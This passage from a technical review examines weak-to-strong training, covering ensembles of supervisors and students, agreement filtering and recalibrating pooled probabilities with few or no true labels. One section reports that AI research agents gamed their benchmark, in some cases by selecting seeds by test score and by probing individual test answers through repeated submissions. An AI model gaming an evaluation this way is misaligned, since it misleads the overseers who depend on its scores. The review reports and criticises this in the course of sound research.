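On the random splits, one supervisor's labels improved the student by at most 1.5 percentage points over having no weak labels, while the pooled labels improved it by 2.1 to 4.6 points. About two thirds to nine tenths of the supervisors' gain from pooling carried over to the student. This is a much larger share than in the GPT-2 experiments, perhaps because the student here is only about twice the size of its supervisors, while GPT-2 XL is about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small.

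The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. On the random ARC split, the student trained on the pooled supervisors' labels closes 87% of the gap between a single supervisor and the student trained entirely on true labels. When the gap is measured from the pooled supervisors instead, the student closes 71% of it.

*EnsemW2S* also reports that ordinary AdaBoost helped on the science-question dataset that Sang and colleagues used, except with models too small to learn much. GPT-2 small may be such a model, which would explain why boosting failed with it. Boosting relies on true labels to find each supervisor's errors, so it suits a trainer who has true answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

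Averaging the supervisors' logits instead of their probabilities brought no improvement. But the method turns the pooled probabilities into definite answers before the student trains on them, so the student gets the same label whether the supervisors gave an answer 51% or 99%. The main results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the supervisors' pooled probabilities or the student's own were calibrated.

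### Averaging losses and choosing between supervisors

Another approach trains one student on several supervisors' labels at once. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) uses a simple version of this as a baseline for its Bayesian method. It computes the student's loss separately for each supervisor's label, then takes a weighted average of the losses. For classification, this turns out to be the same as averaging the labels. The usual training loss for a label y and a student probability f is

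−y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f)

Because y appears only as a multiplier, averaging this expression over several labels gives the same result as replacing y with their average. If one supervisor gives 0.9 and another gives 0.5, training on both with equal weight is the same as training on 0.7, their linear pool.

Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem implies that labels made by averaging supervisors' probabilities are underconfident on the whole if the supervisors are calibrated but sometimes disagree. A student that reproduced these labels would also be underconfident, even though its own predictions were never averaged with another model's.

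*Co-Supervised Learning* chooses between specialised supervisors instead of averaging their labels. This could work well if one supervisor knows chemistry and another knows law, because averaging would mix the expert's label with the other's guess. But choosing a supervisor does not test whether averaged probabilities are more accurate or better calibrated.

### Labels on which two supervisors agree

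*Trust Functions*, published in June 2026, includes a baseline called "Ensemble" that keeps only the questions to which two independent supervisors give the same answer and trains one student on those answers. The method involves no averaging. The table compares it with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of true labels. The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks.

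| Main supervisor | Student | Random weak labels | Agreed labels | Difference | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-1B | 49.0% | 49.2% | +0.2 | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 69.3% | 70.9% | +1.6 | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | +2.0 | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2% | 59.7% | +0.5 | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0% | 74.1% | +0.1 | 74.8% |
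| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 77.2% | −1.3 | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 82.9% | −0.9 | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | −0.9 | 87.0% |

Keeping only agreed labels helped five students and hurt the three largest Qwen students. The supervisors' accuracy may explain the difference. OLMo2-1B answered 43.1% of questions correctly and Qwen3-0.6B 52.6%, so the OLMo experiments had more wrong labels to remove. Burns and colleagues likewise found that selecting confident labels helped only when the labels were very inaccurate. The students' ability before training does not explain the difference, since OLMo2-13B started at 73.8% and gained 2.0 points from the filter, while Qwen3-4B started at 72.0% and lost 1.3.

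For all eight students, two other ways of choosing labels worked better than keeping those on which two supervisors agreed. One was to give a single supervisor five solved examples and keep the labels in which it was most confident. The other was the paper's own method, which trains a small network on labelled questions from another dataset to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer is right.

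*Trust Functions* measures the calibration of the small network's estimates of whether labels are correct, but not the calibration of the students. The expected calibration error of these estimates was about 3 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, and 8 to 11 points on a set of difficult mathematics problems with larger supervisors from the same family.

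### How similar the models' mistakes are

Agreement between two supervisors is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of questions and are right on 84% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, so filtering by agreement removes nothing.

Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who show that the gains from weak-to-strong training depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. A student that makes the same mistakes as its supervisor has little to learn from the labels and no basis for rejecting the wrong ones. This finding concerns one supervisor and one student, and doesn't cover the similarity between students, which matters when pooling them.

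A large pool of students may not be more accurate, even if the students make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a student copies 58% of its supervisor's errors and is right on 75% of questions. It must also be right on 89% of the questions that the supervisor answers correctly. Suppose we train many such students, and each independently has a 58% chance of copying any given error.

| Number of students | Accuracy of their majority vote |
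|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 101 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 70% |

A small group does better because it corrects the students' mistakes on questions that the supervisor got right. In a large group, the majority copies almost every one of the supervisor's errors, because each student is more likely than not to copy it. The vote is then no more accurate than the supervisor, and the benefit of weak-to-strong training is lost. Real students are much more likely to copy some errors than others, so the effect would usually be weaker. It is still a reason to test how accuracy changes with the number of students instead of assuming that more are better.

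### Pooling students of one supervisor

AI agents run by Wen and colleagues devised a method that pools student models. The agents, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000. They had to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with 0.5 billion, and were scored on how well the larger model predicted which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. Wen and colleagues do not say which method achieved this, but they describe one that pools 16 students and reached 0.93.

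Each student is trained with a different random seed, as follows.

1. The method looks inside the untrained student for a direction that separates true from false statements, without using true labels.
2. It compares the answers from this direction with the weak labels. Examples on which the two agree get more weight in training, and the student trains once on the reweighted data.
3. It makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent. An answer is consistent if swapping the order of the two replies doesn't change which reply the student prefers.
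4. At test time, the student judges each pair of replies in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities.

The method then takes the trimmed average of the 16 students' log odds, so it uses a linear pool for the two orders and a trimmed logarithmic pool for the students. Trimming addresses the main weakness of the logarithmic pool by preventing one or two wildly overconfident students from determining the result.

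The published account doesn't report results for the same method with one student or a different pool, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.93 PGR is due to pooling. The best method described without an ensemble had a PGR of 0.78, but it differs in most other respects. Some indirect evidence suggests that the random seed matters. Some agents cheated by training students with many seeds and keeping the one with the best test score, which would have gained them little if all the seeds had done equally well. If students do differ substantially by seed, a pool of 16 would remove most of the error that comes from the seed.

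Wen and colleagues did not report calibration, and their method gives good reason to doubt that the students are well calibrated. Its third step rewards a student for being confident, whether or not it is right. A student that gives consistent answers of 0.99 gets almost five times the reward of one that gives consistent answers of 0.60. The students may therefore be overconfident, and averaging their log odds would correct this only to the extent that they disagree. The final step uses only whether the pooled probability is above 0.5, so a calibration problem would not have affected the method's score.

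The scores also need some caution because the agents could make unlimited submissions, which in effect made the test set part of their training. Some agents worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports a fairer test, in which they applied the two best ideas to new kinds of task. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

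### The test on a production model

The researchers also tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, which does not pool students.

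That method uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's initial prediction. Suppose the untrained student gives a 70% chance that reply A is better, and the supervisor prefers A. If the supervisor is twice as likely to prefer A when A is better as when it is not, the odds that A is better double from 2.33 to 4.67, and the new training label is 0.82. If the supervisor's preference carries no information, the label stays at 0.70. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for different kinds of example, trains the student on the new labels, then repeats with the trained student's predictions. Unlike the product target that Burns and colleagues tried, it can give a weak label less than full weight.

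On the production data, the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it to answer A or B. They had not yet tried letting it reason first. The failure shows that a method tuned on two small models may not work on a large one. The production test did not pool students, so its failure is not evidence against pooling them.

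## Recalibrating a pool without the true answers

Fitting a temperature or extremizing factor to weak labels matches the pool's confidence to its rate of agreement with the supervisor, which may be higher or lower than its accuracy. Suppose a pool states the same confidence in every answer. If it is right on 75% of questions but agrees with the supervisor on 80%, the fitted confidence is 80%, five points too high. If it is right on 90% of questions and a random fifth of the labels are wrong, it agrees with only 74% of the labels, so the fitted confidence is 74%, 16 points too low.

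### Random label errors

Suppose every weak label has the same chance r of being the opposite of the true answer, whatever the question. Write p for the true probability of yes. A weak label is yes if the answer is yes and the label is correct, or if the answer is no and the label is wrong, so

weak-label probability = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

With r = 0.2, a true probability of 0.90 appears as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74. Students that learned these labels perfectly would all give 0.74, and so would any average of them. This underconfidence comes from the labels, so it arises even if the students never disagree. Anyone who knows r can reverse it:

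p = (weak-label probability − r) ÷ (1 − 2r) = (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.90

No single extremizing factor recovers every true probability. A true 0.60 appears as 0.56 and takes a factor of 1.7 to recover, a true 0.90 appears as 0.74 and takes 2.1, and a true 0.99 appears as 0.794 and takes 3.4.

The recovered probability depends heavily on r. A weak-label probability of 0.74 means a true probability of 0.74 if r is 0, 0.80 if r is 0.1 and 0.98 if r is 0.25. Checking 100 weak labels against true answers would estimate an r of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04, so the probability recovered from 0.74 could easily be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.96.

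Supervisors may also miss true yeses more often than they invent false ones. If a is the share of true yeses labelled no, and b is the share of true noes labelled yes, the formula becomes

p = (weak-label probability − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that this still holds when a and b vary from question to question. But to use this result, we would need to know both rates for each question. If a + b = 1, the labels contain no information about the answer.

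Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, uses the same idea to fit a temperature to noisy labels. The method groups predictions by confidence, measures how often each group agrees with the labels, and uses that rate to estimate how often the group is right. It doesn't need to identify the wrong labels, because it uses only the average accuracy of each group. Penso tested it on medical images, with networks trained on true labels and a validation set in which a random 20% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for one architecture.

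| Images | Network's accuracy | No correction | Temperature from true labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Noisy labels, known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8% | 4.5 | 1.4 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| Skin lesions | 91.1% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Colon tissue | 86.0% | 11.5 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 2.5 |

Ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels made calibration worse for all three networks. The skin-lesion network was right on 91% of images but would agree with only about 73% of the noisy labels, so the fitted temperature made its confidence far too low. Using the known error rate removed most of the damage. An earlier study, *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018), also found that a small percentage of wrong labels kept ordinary temperature scaling from finding the best temperature.

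Penso also ran a harder test, estimating the error rates from training labels that were also noisy. This worked fairly well when the classes were balanced. On the full set of chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images show no disease, it failed at low noise levels. With 5% of the labels wrong, the ECE was 12.9 with the estimated rates and 5.7 with ordinary temperature scaling on the same labels. Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate the rates when classes are unbalanced.

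These problems were hard to detect from accuracy. With 20% wrong labels, the colon-tissue network's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but fitting a temperature to those labels raised its ECE from 3.4 to 12.5.

### Shared mistakes

Systematic errors can require the opposite correction. Suppose the supervisor consistently gets a certain kind of question wrong, every student has learned the mistake, and the pool gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.90. The pool's penalty under the logarithmic score is then −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Extremizing by a factor of 2.1, the right correction for the random errors above, raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.99 and doubles the penalty to −ln 0.01 = 4.61.

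Raising the pool's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 improves the log score by only 0.095 on questions the pool gets right. The change therefore improves the average score only if the pool is right at least 96% of the time when it assigns 0.90. With the Brier score, the threshold is 94.5%.

The weak labels and the students' agreement don't show which correction the pool needs. In the table, two supervisors label a large group of questions that the students cannot tell apart.

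| | Random errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency of yes | 90% | 50% |
| Supervisor's errors | 20% of all labels | 48% of true noes labelled yes |
| Frequency of yes among the weak labels | 74% | 74% |
| Every student's probability, and the pool's | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Right probability | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The students agree perfectly in both columns, and any method that uses only their predictions and the weak labels must make the same correction in both. Raising 0.74 to 0.90 would be exactly right in one column but would greatly increase the error in the other. Choosing the best weights for several supervisors' students also requires true labels, for the same reason.

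### What students inherit from their supervisor

The bounds from Yao and colleagues described earlier imply that students that nearly copy a well-calibrated supervisor will be well calibrated too.

As stated, however, the bounds can fail. Suppose half the answers are yes and the supervisor always assigns yes a probability of 0.50, so its ECE is zero. A student assigns yes 0.51 when the answer is yes and 0.49 when it is no. The divergence between them is 0.0002, which should limit the student's ECE to 0.014. But the student is right on every question with 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.49. The bounds do hold if the student's probabilities differ from the supervisor's but group the questions in the same way, because the observed frequency in each group is then the same.

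This exception matters because it resembles successful weak-to-strong training. A student can separate yes from no much better than its supervisor while still giving probabilities close to the supervisor's moderate ones. The student is then underconfident, even if the supervisor was well calibrated.

Yao and colleagues also had models judge which of two replies to a prompt was more harmless. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, with 4,000 examples for fine-tuning on true answers, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. Larger students had higher ECEs, as noted earlier, and a given student's ECE first fell and then rose as its supervisor grew. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off, since larger supervisors can be worse calibrated but may disagree less with the student.

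Training the students for more epochs made them imitate their supervisors more closely. Their ECEs fell towards those of the supervisors, which were 0.049 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.042 for the smallest GPT-2. Their accuracy also fell, and the largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Choosing students by ECE alone would therefore have favoured those that had lost the benefit of weak-to-strong training. The supervisors in these experiments were reasonably calibrated because they had learned from true answers. Students of a supervisor with a strong systematic bias would learn that bias.

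### Treating agreement as independent evidence

Agreement between models can improve accuracy without any true labels, even when it makes a poor guide to confidence. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine language models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions about science, mathematics, law and common sense. Their method infers how reliable each model is from the pattern of answers:

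1. Each model answers each question eight times, and the share of samples that give an answer becomes the model's probability for it.
2. The method assumes that each model gives the true answer with a fixed probability, called its reliability, and otherwise picks at random among the other answers that the models proposed. It also assumes that the models err independently.
3. Starting from equal reliabilities, it calculates how probable each answer is on each question.
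4. It sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that model gave, then repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model, 71.4% for an equal-weight linear pool and 63.0% for a majority vote. Measuring the reliabilities with true labels gave 76.2%, so the labels did not improve accuracy on this benchmark.

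The combined probabilities were overconfident. Their mean confidence was 0.991, about 22 percentage points above their accuracy, and the ECE was 0.223. One cause is that the method counts eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a model with a reliability of 0.7 chooses between two answers and picks A in six samples and B in two. Each sample multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, so the four extra samples for A give odds of about 30 to 1, even though the model picked B a quarter of the time. Counting all eight samples together as one piece of evidence gives odds of only 1.5 to 1.

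When Rozza and colleagues made that change, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 76.7%, but mean confidence fell to 0.917 and ECE to 0.155. The logarithmic score improved from 4.97 to 0.98 on questions where at least one model had proposed the right answer. Much of the remaining overconfidence probably comes from shared mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. This was no more common among models with the same pretraining lineage than among models with different lineages, so choosing different model families did not solve the problem. Adding a shared wrong answer to the statistical model did not help either, and slightly lowered accuracy.

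Agreement between models can lead to the wrong answer. When Rozza and colleagues combined only three models and counted each model's samples as one piece of evidence, the method failed on 58 of the 84 possible combinations, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. It had found a solution in which the models were usually wrong, and that solution fitted the unlabelled answers better than the models' measured reliabilities did.

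These nine models were trained on different data. Students trained on one supervisor's labels have more in common, so treating their predictions as independent would probably exaggerate their confidence even more.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report a case where agreement between models was a reason for less confidence. They asked three models to estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would complete a software task. On 100 tasks, the agents succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. When the models judged the tasks in advance, all three agreed on success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

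Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining each model's estimate from before the attempt with one made after seeing the finished code. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Before | After | Average | Lower of the two | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 42 | 37 | 32 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 36 | 31 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 78 |

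Taking the lower estimate gave the best calibration of these options for all three models, without using any true outcomes. It worked because both estimates were much too high, and it would make an underconfident pool worse. The models were still overconfident by 26 to 54 points. Taking the lower estimate also lost some information for two of the models. The higher estimate was better at distinguishing successes from failures, with a ROC AUC of 0.68 against 0.57 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.65 against 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.5.

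Correcting the estimates with true outcomes worked far better. For GPT-5.2-Codex, fitting a slope and a constant to the later estimates reduced the expected calibration error from 42 points to 1. Predicting the overall success rate of 35% for every task would have reduced it at least as much.

### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

A calibrated model can partly replace true labels, even if it is less accurate than the model being corrected. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, assume that such a reference model exists and that both models' predictions are available on the same unlabelled questions. Their method compares the two sets of predictions to find contradictions.

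In the main example, the stronger model gives an event a probability of 0.10 half the time and 0.70 the other half, which implies an overall frequency of 40%. The reference always gives 0.50. If the reference is calibrated, the true frequency is 50%, so the stronger model cannot be calibrated. The method makes the smallest change that removes this contradiction. For the Brier score, it adds 0.10 to both predictions, giving 0.20 and 0.80.

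This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 as long as half of the occasions turn out to be yes, no matter which half. Kong and colleagues prove the general result for a wide class of proper scores. For every set of true answers under which the reference is calibrated, the score improves by at least the distance between the old and new predictions, using the distance measure that corresponds to that score.

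The guarantee doesn't hold when the predictions don't contradict each other. Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some set of true answers would make both calibrated, and they prove that no correction is then certain to help. For example, if the stronger model predicts 0.20 and 0.80 and the reference always predicts 0.50, the true frequencies might be 5% and 95%, in which case the stronger model should be more confident, or 35% and 65%, in which case it should be less confident.

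Averaging the probabilities of calibrated students makes the pool underconfident, but its average probability of yes still matches the base rate, so comparing the pool with the base rate alone would reveal no contradiction. The weak supervisor is a natural reference, since Burns and colleagues found their weak labels typically well calibrated. But students learn to match the supervisor's probabilities, which tends to remove the contradictions that the method needs.

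An uncalibrated reference can make the Brier score worse. In the main example, moving to 0.20 and 0.80 brings no improvement if the true frequency is 45% instead of 50%, and it worsens the score if the frequency is below 45%. Kong and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for uncalibrated references, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the square root of the reference's calibration error.

The experiments used a pretrained language model as the reference and a version of it trained to follow instructions as the stronger model. This training often improves accuracy but makes models overconfident. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions.

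| Model family | Pretrained reference | Instruction-trained model | After correction without labels | After temperature scaling with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

For two of the three families, the label-free correction worked better than temperature scaling with labels, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The correction was much less effective for LLaMA, whose pretrained model gave many low-confidence answers and so contributed less. Replacing the reference with one that gave every option the same probability produced much smaller improvements. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses a pretrained model for calibration and needs no labels, but according to Kong and colleagues it has no worst-case guarantee.

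The students' own pretrained model could be a better reference than their supervisor, because it has not learned the supervisor's mistakes. Nobody in these studies tried this on a pool of students. Kong and colleagues also recommend using a small set of true labels to check that the reference is better calibrated, unless there is another good reason to believe it is.

### What a few true labels can fix

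With a small set of true labels, a trainer can at least judge whether to raise or lower a pooled probability. In the earlier example, the right value for a pooled 0.74 was either 0.90 or 0.50. Suppose the trainer checks 20 of those questions, raises the probability if at least 15 answers are yes, and lowers it otherwise. The trainer would choose the wrong direction about 1% of the time if the right value is 0.90 and about 2% of the time if it is 0.50.

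Estimating the size of the correction takes more labels. Suppose a pool's confidence is 0.80 for every answer and 90% of its answers are right, so the right extremizing factor is 1.58. The table shows the factor a trainer would estimate if the sample accuracy were one standard error below or above 90%.

| True labels | Accuracy in the sample | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% to 97% | 1.16 to 2.44 |
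| 50 | 86% to 94% | 1.30 to 2.02 |
| 200 | 88% to 92% | 1.43 to 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 89% to 91% | 1.51 to 1.66 |

With 20 labels, there is also a 12% chance that the sample contains no mistakes, in which case the best-fitting factor is infinite. A trainer can avoid this by capping the factor or pulling it towards 1.

Whether fitting is worthwhile depends on how wrong the pool is and how many labels are available. Estimating one number from n labels worsens the expected logarithmic score by roughly 1/(2n), compared with knowing the right value. With 50 labels this loss is about 0.01, while correcting 0.80 to 0.90 improves the score by 0.037, so most of the benefit remains. But a pool of four students of one supervisor might need only the small correction from 0.80 to 0.82 estimated earlier, which improves the score by just 0.0013. With fewer than about 390 labels, the expected loss from fitting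 error exceeds that improvement, and it is better to leave the pool alone.

In experiments, fitting one parameter takes fairly few labels, though more labels still improve calibration. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, gave an ECE of 1.1 percentage points with 5,000 labelled examples and 2.4 with 250. Two methods more flexible than temperature scaling had similar ECEs with 5,000 examples but ECEs of about 3.5 with 250.

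If some questions need higher probabilities and others need lower ones, a single factor cannot correct both, however many labels are used to fit it. Suppose a pool always gives its answer a probability of 0.90, but is right on 99% of ordinary questions and only 50% of a special kind that makes up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 89%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated, and the fitted factor would be close to 1. The pool would remain underconfident on most questions and badly overconfident on the rest.

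*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) examines Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options, such as categories for customer-support tickets. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with many options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3 points over all 1,065 questions, but the ECEs for each question type averaged 14.3. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 17.3. Fitting a separate temperature to each type reduced the per-type average to 7.3, and doing so with only 10 labels per type reduced it to 8.9.

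A trainer with a pool of students could do the same by sorting the questions by subject or format, if the supervisor's mistakes follow those divisions. The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the pool will be used on. When Khan and Misri left one of their seven test sets out of the fitting and tested on it, the average ECE was 9.9 instead of 7.3. Their labels came from another language model, so even the corrected probabilities estimate how often Laya's answers match that model's, which may differ from how often they are correct.
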